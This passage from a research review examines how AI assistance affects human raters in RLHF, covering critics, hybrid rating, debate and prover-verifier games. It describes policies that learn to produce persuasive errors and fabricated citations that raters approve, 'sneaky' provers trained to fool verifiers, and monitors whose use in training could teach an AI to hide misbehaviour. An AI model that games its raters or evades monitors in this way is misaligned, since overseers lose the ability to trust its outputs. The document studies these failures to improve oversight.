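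Extra computing time also helps. In a test on known problems in OpenAI's own code, the reviewer caught many serious ones using only a small fraction of the tokens needed to write the code, and more time mainly reduced false alarms. Cutting the time hurt its performance more on model-written code than on human-written code, which is discouraging for rater assistance, where all the code comes from a model. The test included only problems people had already confirmed, so it couldn't show whether a longer review found new ones.

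### Critics trained on results, and critics in labelling

Some newer critics are trained on whether their critiques lead to better revisions. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* used no human ratings and instead rewarded a critic when another model used its critique to write a better program. Over repeated rounds of critique and revision, this improved results on difficult programming benchmarks by up to 106.1% in relative terms. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) similarly rewards critiques that lead to preferred revisions.

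This avoids rewarding a critic for invented bugs that sound expert. But the critic learns to help a model, and a critique that leads a model to the right revision may not show a rater what was wrong. If the reward comes from tests, a developer could also use those tests to score the policy without a rater. *Aletheia* (2026) examines models that judge code without running it, which could be useful where tests are hard to run. It trained these models on programs whose results were known and found that small ones benefited most from learning from their own attempts.

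Several recent critics serve coding agents, too. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trained small critics to give larger coding agents general advice, which raised six agents' solve rates by 5.6–16.0%. *Meet Jules' sharpest critic and most valuable ally* (Korevec, Hassen and Zhang, 2025) describes a critic in Google's coding agent Jules that reviews every proposed change before the user sees it. If the critic works well, the user has fewer errors to find. The remaining errors are ones the critic missed, so showing the same critic's comments to a rater would probably add little.

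Human critiques still contribute to reward models. *EnGRICH* used critiques derived from human ones for 12,000 of its 60,000 training comparisons and only a preferred answer for the rest. The critiques give the reward model some information about why people preferred an answer, but they don't help people choose between answers.

The closest published evidence on AI help in labelling comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which built a large preference dataset and compared several ways of labelling answers with a trusted set of human labels. Language models agreed with that set more often when they had human guidance, and more often still when the system also retrieved relevant examples. The best combination outperformed both people alone and language models alone. However, people were guiding a model that did much of the labelling, whereas CriticGPT was meant to guide people. The trusted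 labels also came from people, so a wrong answer that fooled them would have counted as correct.

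## Which forms of help raters follow too readily

Help can also make raters less accurate. A rater who sees an assistant's verdict with a fluent reason for it may stop checking the answer and adopt the assistant's mistakes. If many raters copy the same assistant, these mistakes won't cancel out in training.

Researchers usually define over-reliance as accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, according to *Show me the evidence* (2026), which examines fact-checking with AI support. Counting such cases doesn't show that the help did harm, because items that an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too, and the rater might have made the same mistake alone. A better test compares the accuracy of raters with and without the assistant's help on only the items the assistant gets wrong. If the assisted raters are less accurate, they rely on it too much. The same comparison on items the assistant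 gets right shows how much its help improves accuracy.

### A fluent reason for a wrong verdict

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared forms of help with 80 crowdworkers in five groups. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true, from a collection that people had written to fool others. One group saw only the claims. A second group also saw ten Wikipedia passages, a third saw ChatGPT's verdict and explanation, a fourth saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false, and a fifth saw both the passages and the single explanation. ChatGPT's single explanations gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

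| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 43% |

Over all claims, people with the explanation were right 74% of the time and people with the passages 73%, compared with 59% for people without help. People took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. A developer who looked only at these figures would choose the explanation and miss that, when ChatGPT was wrong, its explanation lowered accuracy from 49% to 35%, which is worse than guessing. People spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, and many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted from the passages.

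Showing the passages as well didn't solve the problem. According to the paper's introduction, this significantly reduced over-reliance, but in the detailed results the difference between 35% and 43% is not significant. The figures are rough because each group made only about 70 judgements of claims that ChatGPT got wrong.

People who resisted a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT labeled as false a claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave details that confirmed both parts. Raters can't count on such contradictions, because in the experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, the policy's arguments contradicted themselves less often after RLHF.

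If the rates in the table held for any assistant, people with explanations would do better than people with passages only when the assistant was right more than about 70% of the time. With an assistant that was right 60% of the time, people with explanations would score 66% and people with passages would score 69%. Explanations are therefore a poor choice for items that are difficult for an AI, which are the ones a developer most needs people to check.

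### Sending people only the uncertain items

Raters with AI help can do better than unassisted raters and still do worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

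The same researchers now run an automated version of the review, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), in which AI agents find and read the studies. It covers 420 papers on generative AI, with a similar result. People with AI help scored 0.53 standard deviations above people without it, but 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. The researchers also checked the agents' work on just 30 papers at each stage.

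Hybrid rating is meant to avoid that shortfall. The developer accepts the AI's verdict where its confidence is high and has people rate the rest. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested the method at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users. Each sentence's gold label, accurate or inaccurate, was the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers.

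The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations, reason about each claim and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted attempts and took the majority verdict. The rater's confidence was the share of the remaining attempts that gave that verdict. If 20 of 33 remaining attempts gave the verdict "accurate", the confidence would be 0.61.

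The AI alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Single raters, recruited online and without special skill in fact-checking, were right on 75.1%, and their majority vote was right on 80.6%. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the vote, still below the AI.) Jain and colleagues then set a threshold of 0.62. On the 280 sentences at or below it, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, and the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time.

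The published percentages imply roughly these numbers of correct verdicts:

| | 1,638 sentences above the threshold | 280 sentences at or below it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 1,513 | 169 | 1,682 (87.7%) |
| Hybrid, raters without help | 1,513 | 200 | 1,713 (89.3%) |
| Hybrid, raters with evidence | 1,513 | 237 | 1,750 (91.2%) |

The published figure for the last row is 91.3%; the difference is due to rounding. In that row, raters saw the AI's search results and the quotations it chose, but not its reasoning or verdict.

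Raters were less accurate than the AI overall, but they improved total accuracy because they saw only the sentences on which they were better than the AI. The method needs an AI whose confidence reflects its accuracy, and people whose accuracy falls less than the AI's on items that are hard for the AI. Even perfect raters would have raised total accuracy only to 93.5%, because about 125 of the AI's mistakes were on sentences that it was confident about and no person checked. A developer would have to audit a random sample of the unchecked sentences to find such mistakes.

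Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they picked the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which slightly inflates the result. But the gain didn't depend on one exact threshold, since a range of values below 0.74 did better than the AI alone.

### One assistant, shown in different ways

The team then varied how much of the AI's work raters could see. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, judged sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.75 or less. One group had no help. The others saw either different combinations of the search results, the selected evidence, the reasoning, the verdict and the confidence, or two full outputs supporting opposite verdicts. The table covers the 280 sentences at or below the 0.62 threshold and leaves out some combinations. "No clear change" means no statistically significant difference from the group without help.

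| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Verdict alone | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | No clear change | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
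| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | No clear change | 84% | Worse |
| Two opposing outputs | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% is unpublished but follows from the other two figures in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%. Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict raised raters' accuracy by about 15 points where the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 where the AI was wrong. These gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so anyone looking only at overall accuracy would have concluded that the help was harmless but of little value.

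Evidence without conclusions was the only form that helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. These raters couldn't copy the AI's verdict because they never saw it. Jain and colleagues point out that the AI's quotations may also have been sound even where its conclusion was not. Software had checked that every quotation appeared word for word in the search results, so raters didn't have to worry about invented ones, though a genuine quotation taken out of context could still mislead them.

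The result for evidence is promising but not firm. Its improvement over no help had a p-value of 0.023, but the team compared nine forms of help with the same unassisted group, and a standard correction for nine comparisons would require a value below about 0.006. One chart in the paper also puts the unassisted group's accuracy at 69.3% rather than 67.3%, which would reduce the gain from 6 points to 4, though 67.3% fits the rest of the data better. The results do not give a false positive rate, because they separate sentences by whether the AI was right rather than by whether the sentence was correct.

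Raters relied too much on the assistant even though the tutorial and the display both warned them that it was still learning and made mistakes. The problem persisted in further groups, where raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% right. Those who saw the reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on sentences the AI got wrong than raters with the same bonus and no help. Haste doesn't fully explain this, since raters took longer per sentence with every form of help than without it. They may have spent the extra time reading the AI's argument instead of forming their own.

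### What changes when raters improve

In a third wave of experiments, Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, many of whom had already done this task or similar ones. Without help, single raters scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. On the 280 uncertain sentences, they scored 74.1%, up from 67.3% in the second wave.

Evidence no longer gave these raters a significant advantage. The full output, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%, which was statistically significant. The totals from hybrid rating followed the same pattern: 90.3% when raters had no help, 90.5% with evidence and 88.9% with the full output.

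This casts some doubt on the earlier 91.3%. The 89.3% came from first-wave raters working without help, but the evidence run was open to everyone who had taken part before. Practised raters later reached 90.3% without help, so practice probably accounts for part of the two-point rise. The waves aren't strictly comparable, because the number of verdicts per majority vote differed. No one assigned raters to practise or not, so the improvement could also partly reflect weaker raters dropping out.

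The results suggest that training raters and also giving them an assistant will improve accuracy by less than the sum of the two separate gains. Better raters have less to learn from the assistant and more to lose by copying it. On the 280 sentences, a second-wave rater who copied every AI verdict would have lost about 7 points, and a third-wave rater almost 14. The same assistant can therefore help beginners but harm them once training has made them better raters.

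A developer should test the course and the help together by comparing four groups of raters, who get only the course, only the help, both, or neither. The developer has to repeat the test as raters gain experience. If trained raters do no better with help, the developer can drop the help or limit it to evidence that saves raters from searching. The developer could also try onboarding, which teaches raters when to trust the assistant, but it had mixed results in the experiments by Mozannar and colleagues.

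Seeded items can reveal over-reliance during ordinary work if the assistant's verdict on some of them is known to be wrong. The developer would withhold the assistant's help from a random half of raters and compare the two halves' accuracy on those items. Each half would need to give about 140 verdicts for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 61.5% to 45%. Detecting a fall of 5 points would take about 1,500 verdicts from each half, so mild over-reliance could easily go unnoticed.

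### Harder tasks and a newer model

Hybrid rating was barely more accurate than the AI alone in a follow-up led by Jain that covered more kinds of task. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026; not the team that counted invented references) assembled 1,886 questions from nine existing tests of knowledge, factual accuracy, long-document reading and deception detection. They set the thresholds on one part of the data and measured results on another, which avoids the flaw in the earlier study. On 952 test questions, the best hybrid scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini alone and 49.9% for a majority vote among people.

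That gain of 0.4 points is about four questions, far too few for the study to distinguish from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have reached about 78% accuracy. The AI's confidence gave little help in finding those questions, and on the deception tests it predicted the AI's mistakes no better than chance. This is discouraging because people had strengths on those tests. In one set, they recognised social manipulation, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats.

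Xu and colleagues also gave people help on the questions the AI was least confident about. When people saw its two most likely answers with short explanations, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, while the AI alone scored 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, and only the first increase was statistically significant. The researchers call this over-reliance, but it doesn't meet the test described earlier, because people did no worse with help on the questions the AI got wrong. Still, the help seldom enabled them to correct the AI, and they tended to choose its first suggestion even when the second was right.

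Another form of help split each question into smaller ones and asked people about the parts the AI was unsure of. It raised accuracy by 25 points on a reading test and lowered it by 42 on graduate-level science questions, though each figure is based on few questions. It had no effect on accuracy in detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening, for instance, the model produced questions about gardening and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. Raters who work through a model's list of checks could similarly miss an error if the list leaves out the important check.

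### Arguments for both sides

When raters see a case for each answer, they have no single verdict to copy. In debate, a fuller form of this approach, two copies of a model argue for opposing answers over several rounds and a judge picks the winner. Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser who argues for one answer.

Two recent experiments favour debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The adviser did the most harm among people who accepted the scientific consensus, whose accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when it argued against their initial view.

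In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the adviser. By design, about half of the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a conversation with an adviser.

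The debate result is less impressive than the 16-point rise suggests. The judges started below 50%, so guessing at random after reading the debate would have raised their accuracy by almost 9 points on average. The percentages imply that the group had 92 judges, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing. Debate clearly weakened mistaken beliefs, but it's less certain that it led judges to the correct answers.

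The comparison with an adviser also needs care because the adviser was wrong half the time. Carro and colleagues had it argue for each of the two statements in separate runs. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that an adviser who must defend an answer it wouldn't choose can be an artificially weak baseline for debate. A developer's assistant would normally give its own answer, which would be right for most items.

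In Si and colleagues' study, explanations for both sides reduced over-reliance, but they also deprived people of ChatGPT's verdict when it was right. The rates in their table imply that, with an assistant that was right half the time, people would score 65% with two-sided explanations and 61% with a single one. With ChatGPT's actual accuracy of 78%, they would score 69% and 76% respectively. People would score higher with two-sided explanations only if the assistant were right less than about 60% of the time.

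Two experiments in which the AI gave its own answer are consistent with that calculation. Jain and colleagues showed raters opposing outputs. The raters did not over-rely on the AI, but they did no better than people without help, even where the AI's own verdict was right. The two outputs together were twice as long as any other form of help, and the model had not been trained to argue both sides, so a better version might help more.

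In the other experiment, reported in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could consult GPT-3.5, which the researchers described as usually but not always correct. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. This half were right more often than the others when the model's own answer was wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that analysis. Overall, they scored 73%, against 69% for the others, and the planned tests found no significant benefit. Their stated confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right than the others' was.

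Two-sided arguments help raters only when one side is visibly weaker. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people most often chose the side that seemed more convincing. ChatGPT's argument for the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins just repeated the invented ranking, and some people believed it. In other cases, ChatGPT ignored its instructions and gave the same verdict on both sides, which revealed the answer. Models that argue better for a false claim will give fewer such clues.

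Debate may be more clearly useful when the judge can't see all the evidence. Carro and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, debate worked better than an adviser when the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge, but its results were inconsistent when everyone had the same information. A rater with three minutes to read a long article falls between these two cases. Opposing debaters could point the rater to the lines that matter, and the rater could check that those lines are in the article.

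### Deciding before seeing advice

Raters can also give their own verdict before they see the assistant's. This is one of several techniques, called cognitive forcing, that interrupt people so that they think for themselves. It is meant to counter anchoring, the tendency of people who see a recommendation first to stay close to it (*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, 2024). Anchoring may explain why the raters mentioned earlier settled on the first of two suggestions.

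*To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance significantly more than explanations did. It worked best for people who enjoy demanding thought, so the raters most likely to copy an assistant may benefit least. People also rated the most effective versions lowest. A developer who lets raters choose their form of help, or chooses it based on what they say they like, will probably end up with one that raters follow too readily.

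Making people stop and think may not be enough to help them catch errors if the prompt directs them to the wrong thing. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people looked for errors in an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some had to examine the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what-if questions, some did both, and some had no prompt. The what-if group had the highest estimated accuracy, but the group that examined assumptions did worse than the group with no prompt. The researchers didn't correct for making several comparisons, so this ranking is only tentative evidence.

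Raters can also rely too much on a model when they decide on an answer first. Everyone in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues answered before consulting the model. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's answer every time. They moved towards the model's answer when it was right and, less strongly, when it was wrong. No group skipped the first answer, so the experiment can't show whether giving one reduced over-reliance.

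People reached the right answer in 72 conversations where the model had given a wrong one. In 40 of these, they had drawn out contradictions or combined information from several questions. In another 20, the model had changed to the right answer. In a second study by the same team, people became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

Having raters decide before they see the assistant's advice takes extra time, so a developer could require it only on a random sample of items and record each rater's verdict before and after the advice. With gold labels for the sample, the developer can compare how many right verdicts became wrong with how many wrong ones became right. Suppose 100 raters judge an item that the assistant gets wrong, and 60 are right at first but only 45 after seeing its advice. If 20 switched from right to wrong and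 5 from wrong to right, the developer can ask the 20 what persuaded them and change or remove that part of the display.

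## Whether the model learns to get past better raters

Better raters improve the labels on the outputs they judge. Training the model on those labels then changes its outputs, and the new ones may contain errors that the same raters can't catch. So the benefit of a rater course or a critic also depends on how the model changes in response.

### An invented example of a policy that adapts

Suppose a policy faces questions it can't answer. If raters approve its response 30% of the time when it admits this and 60% of the time when it gives a wrong answer with a fabricated citation, training favours the fabrication.

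The developer teaches raters to open every citation and retrains the reward model on their new judgements. Raters' approval of fabricated citations falls to 20%, so the policy now gets more reward for admitting ignorance than for fabricating a citation. Admitting ignorance remains the better-rewarded choice until the policy produces another kind of persuasive error, such as a real quotation taken out of context, that raters still approve 60% of the time.

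Coverage matters because the policy can move to whichever pattern still works. Suppose raters approve each of five equally common patterns 60% of the time, and a course lowers their average approval of four of them to 20%. The false positive rate on existing outputs falls from 60% to 28%. But raters still approve the fifth pattern 60% of the time, so once training has moved the policy to that pattern, the false positive rate returns to 60%.

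The time this takes depends on how rare the new pattern is. In a simple model of training, each step multiplies the odds of one behaviour over another by e^(difference in approval rates). For approval rates of 60% and 30%, that is e^0.3, or about 1.35. If the policy starts with one misused quotation for every 1,000 admissions of ignorance, the two become equally common after ln(1000)/0.3, or about 23, steps. Starting with one for every million takes 46 steps, so a pattern that is a thousand times rarer takes only twice as long. But training can't reward an answer that the policy never writes. If the policy writes 100,000 answers to such questions during training, a pattern that occurs once in a million has only about a 10% chance of appearing.

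The developer also has to refresh the labels before a rare fault becomes common. If misused quotations start in one in 1,000 of these answers, they appear in 8% after 15 steps and 89% after 30. The steps are arbitrary units, but the example shows that a rare fault can become the usual answer between two rounds of labelling.

Rewarding honest uncertainty works even against patterns that nobody has discovered. If raters approved admissions of ignorance 65% of the time, then on questions the policy had no chance of answering correctly, admitting ignorance would beat any error that raters approved 60% of the time. But the policy would also decline some questions it could have answered. If raters approve right answers 90% of the time and wrong ones 20%, the policy does best by answering only when it has more than a 64% chance of being right. That threshold was 14% when raters approved admissions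 30% of the time.

The protection is weaker on questions the policy has some chance of getting right. If its wrong answers follow a pattern that developers haven't discovered and raters approve 60% of the time, answering earns more reward on average than admitting ignorance whenever the chance of being right is above 17%. Developers therefore still have to find new patterns, but they could start by checking how much their raters mark down admissions of ignorance. Hosking and colleagues found that a refusal lowered scores far more than factual errors did.

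### How wrong labels reach the reward model

The policy learns from raters' mistakes only to the extent that the reward model reproduces them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in some of Anthropic's 160,800 public training comparisons. Wu trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters and tested them on 8,552 comparisons with unaltered labels.

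Wu measured the strength of the reward signal as the average gap between the scores of the preferred and the rejected answer. This gap halved when 16.3% of the labels were swapped for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one, on top of the mistakes already in the data. Yet the usual measure of a reward model, the share of comparisons in which it scores the preferred answer higher, barely changed. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

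The formula that links scores to choices explains most of this. If raters prefer the better answer in 80% of comparisons, the reward model scores it about 1.39 points higher. Swapping 22% of the labels at random lowers the 80% to about 67% and halves the lead to 0.70 points. The better answer still scores higher, so a measure that counts only which answer scores higher doesn't change.

To test whether weaker signals lead to worse outputs, Wu had a model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used the reward models to pick the best. Picking helped less as more labels were wrong, and it didn't help at all when half were wrong, because the labels then carried no information. Every reward model, including the one trained on half-wrong labels, gave its chosen answers higher scores when it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching the scores would have seen steady improvement.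 The experiment did not include reinforcement learning, and it measured quality with the reward model trained on unaltered labels, so any mistake in the original data would have counted as correct.

Random mistakes also made the smaller reward model rely more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with unaltered labels to 0.29 with 30% of the labels swapped. So even random mistakes can leave the policy something to exploit, because it is easier to make an answer longer than to make it correct.

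### Random and consistent mistakes

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk explain that random mistakes average out if every label is a noisy sample of the same stable preference. But if raters share a mistake, collecting more labels increases the reward model's confidence in it.

Two sets of 1,000 comparisons could each have 100 wrong labels but affect the reward model differently. If the mistakes in the first set are random, about 90% of the labels are right for every kind of answer, and the reward model still learns to prefer right answers, though less strongly. In the second set, all 100 mistakes might favor a wrong answer with a fabricated citation over a right answer with no citation. The reward model can then learn to always prefer answers with fabricated citations, and the policy can fabricate one whenever it can't answer a question.

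The second reward model would also score higher when tested against the same raters' labels. If the raters' mistakes are random, even a reward model that is always right would match only about 90% of the labels, while one that has learned a consistent mistake can match all of them. To find the problem, the developer needs gold labels and separate results for each kind of answer.

Wu's experiments support part of this argument. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of comparisons with the closest scores, the smaller reward model reversed its preference on 40% of the test comparisons. Swapping the 30% with the widest gaps reversed only 23%, so the damage depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many. Persuasive errors probably produce close comparisons, since they look about as good as right answers. But the close comparisons shared no feature, such as a citation, that a policy could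 copy, so the experiment doesn't show how easily a policy would exploit a consistent mistake.

A critic that all raters share can lead them to miss the same errors. Suppose that unaided raters miss 30% of errors, each independently of the others. A majority vote of five raters misses 16% of the errors, and a vote of 25 misses less than 2%. Now suppose that all the raters use the same critic, which never flags one kind of error that makes up a tenth of the total. Raters take the lack of criticism as a sign that the output is correct and miss 90% of those errors, but with the critic's help they miss only 7% of the rest. The average rater now misses about 15% of all errors, down from 30%. But a vote of 25 raters now misses 10%, up from less than 2%, because nearly all the raters miss the same ones.

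A reward model combines labels from many similar comparisons much as a vote does, so it could learn the critic's blind spot even though each rater had become more accurate. Unaided raters share blind spots too, so the example is unfair to the critic in that respect. A critic makes things worse only if its blind spots are more widely shared than theirs. Nobody knows whether they are, since the CriticGPT researchers assumed that better labels would improve the policy and didn't test it.

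Withholding the critic on some tasks, as in the earlier test for over-reliance, would show this. Using several different critics might also help, though critics trained on similar data may miss similar errors.

It also makes sense to keep one good check out of the reward. Shah and colleagues warn that using a monitor as a training signal could lead an AI system to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. If the developer uses a second critic only for audits, training doesn't directly push the policy to get past it. The labels improve somewhat less as a result, but the audits stay useful for longer.

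### Training the policy to be checkable

A developer can also train the policy to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI on grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. One model from the GPT-4 family, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scored how likely each solution was to be correct. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power.

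Each round of training had three steps:

1. The verifier learned to score right solutions above wrong ones, from equal numbers of each.
2. The prover wrote solutions in one of two roles, which the prompt assigned at random. In the "helpful" role, it earned the most for right solutions that the verifier scored highly. In the "sneaky" role, it earned the most for wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.
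3. The researchers added the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data, and both models started the next round from their original versions.

The aim was to train a prover whose correct solutions the verifier accepts (completeness) and a verifier that no similar prover can fool with a wrong solution (soundness). Kirchner and colleagues prove that an ideal version of the game reaches equilibrium only when both conditions hold. The proof doesn't cover real language models, so experiments are needed to show how close training comes to meeting these conditions.

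The sneaky solutions became subtler over the rounds. In one problem, a father is five times as old as Shawna, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3, so the father is 45. A sneaky solution from the third round multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three and arrived at 75. This is the kind of persuasive error described earlier, with one wrong step followed by consistent reasoning.

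The rounds resemble the invented example of the adapting policy. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that a trick that fooled the verifier in one round no longer worked in the next, so the prover had to find another, and each new trick took more training steps to find. The researchers also trained separate provers only to attack the verifier. After the first round, none of these provers fooled a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power within the limit of 8,000 steps. The smaller verifier from the main experiment remained exploitable for several rounds.

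In another version of the experiment, which is closer to RLHF, the prover had no assigned role and earned reward only for the verifier's score. Each round continued until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were right. The researchers then added its solutions, correctly labelled, to the verifier's training data. In later rounds, the prover generally needed more steps to reach that point, which suggests that new labels can do more than correct the specific errors each round exposes. However, the verifiers from this version didn't always resist other kinds of attack better, and a pilot study found no significant improvement in people's ability to judge the prover's solutions.

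Raters are also harder to update than a verifier. The researchers had the right answer to every problem and could train a new verifier on many examples each round. They also kept earlier tricks in the verifier's training data. Raters' training would need to include earlier tricks too, because a policy could return to one once raters stopped looking for it.

With one form of the reward, the helpful and sneaky solutions kept distinct styles. The researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognise these styles instead of finding mistakes, which would explain why it didn't become steadily harder to fool. Raters can learn the same kind of shortcut, as did the rater in the earlier example who rejected precise statistics.

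### Whether people could check the solutions

In the main human study, 75 people judged solutions, with up to 45 seconds for each one. The researchers excluded four people whose verdicts were no better than chance and analysed 15,983 judgements. Each person saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each stage of training.

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover only to reach the right final answer. It became much more accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions grew longer until they were largely unintelligible. OpenAI reported that people made nearly twice as many mistakes on these highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. Because half of the solutions were right, J equals 1 minus twice the overall error rate. If the error rate had risen from 15% to 28%, for example, J would have fallen from 0.70 to 0.44.

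People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, they did about as well as they had with the original model's solutions. The model's accuracy rose about half as much as it did with training on final answers alone. The researchers call the lost half of the gain a "legibility tax".

People's accuracy on the sneaky solutions fell over the rounds, which suggests that errors that fool a small model also tend to fool people. The result comes from the same pilot study, in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could have lowered their accuracy, although practice should have raised it. The researchers describe the pilot as potentially flawed. If the result holds, a sneaky prover could supply difficult practice items for raters. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using one to train critics, which would spare people from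 having to plant errors by hand.

The method also needs known answers during training, and the researchers have tested it on only one fairly easy set of problems. They hope that a model trained this way on checkable questions will also write clearer answers to questions that can't be checked. They didn't test that, so we don't know whether the method works for long arguments and advice, where developers most need raters.

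Later work has tried to remove the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) first trained one model, the solver, to get answers right, then trained a second, the translator, to rewrite each solution so that a small verifier could check it, while keeping the solver's answer. The translator kept that answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone. Their version of the original method reached only 22.3%, though they note that the model had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may account for some of the difference.

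Kim and Lee report that the translated solutions were generally shorter and better structured, but they ran no human study. This matters because the solver was wrong 43% of the time and the translator had to keep the solver's wrong answers. A clear rewrite could make a mistake easier to spot or more convincing, and only a test with people would show which.

### What tests and AI judges still reward

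Automatic tests and AI judges can reward persuasive errors too.

| Source of the reward | Persuasive errors that can still earn it |
|---|---|
| Retrained raters | Patterns the course left out, and errors that take too long to check |
| Raters with a critic | Errors that the critic leaves out and raters don't notice themselves |
| Tests of a program | Programs that fail only on inputs the tests don't include |
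| A key of final answers | Faulty reasoning that ends in the right answer |
| AI judges | Answers that show surface signs of quality, and errors too subtle for the judge |

A confident tone or an invented citation doesn't affect whether an output passes a test. But an output can pass and still be wrong in ways the tests don't cover. In the experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, a reward based on two simple tests produced programs that failed the other tests.

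A complete answer key never rewards a wrong final answer, but training on one can still make a model's mistakes hard to catch. Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover on final answers alone, and people found its solutions increasingly hard to check, especially on problems it couldn't reliably solve. They had trouble catching its mistakes because the solutions were hard to follow. A developer who replaces raters with an answer key may still need to train for clarity if people will later rely on the answers.

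AI judges can choose the better answer for a poor reason. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* describes a request for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a length limit. OpenAI's o3-mini picked the same response as human experts, but partly because the response had emojis and a heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters. OpenAI's larger o3 noticed that the other response exceeded the limit and never mentioned the product's name. A policy trained on verdicts like o3-mini's could learn to write "under 100 characters" above advertisements that are longer than that.

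The same project compared 19 models' reasons with those of human experts, and even the best model matched only about 40% of the experts' reasons. This suggests that a judge's agreement with human verdicts is weak evidence that it would detect the same errors once a policy has changed. Some of the judges' unmatched reasons may have been valid, so the result doesn't mean that 60% of their reasoning was wrong.

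AI judges can also change their verdicts under pressure. Wu asked models to choose between two answers, then told them the one they had rejected was much better and asked them to reconsider. Across 13 models, the median switching rate was 91.4%. The pressure came from the person questioning the judge, so the result doesn't show that a judge would favor an answer because its text claims to be better. Developers could easily test for that.

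A single AI judge also makes consistent mistakes more likely, because the same model labels every comparison. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that bias or overconfidence in the judge can distort what the policy learns. A group of human raters includes some people who check differently, unless a shared critic or a narrow training course has taught them all to look in the same places.

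### The missing experiment

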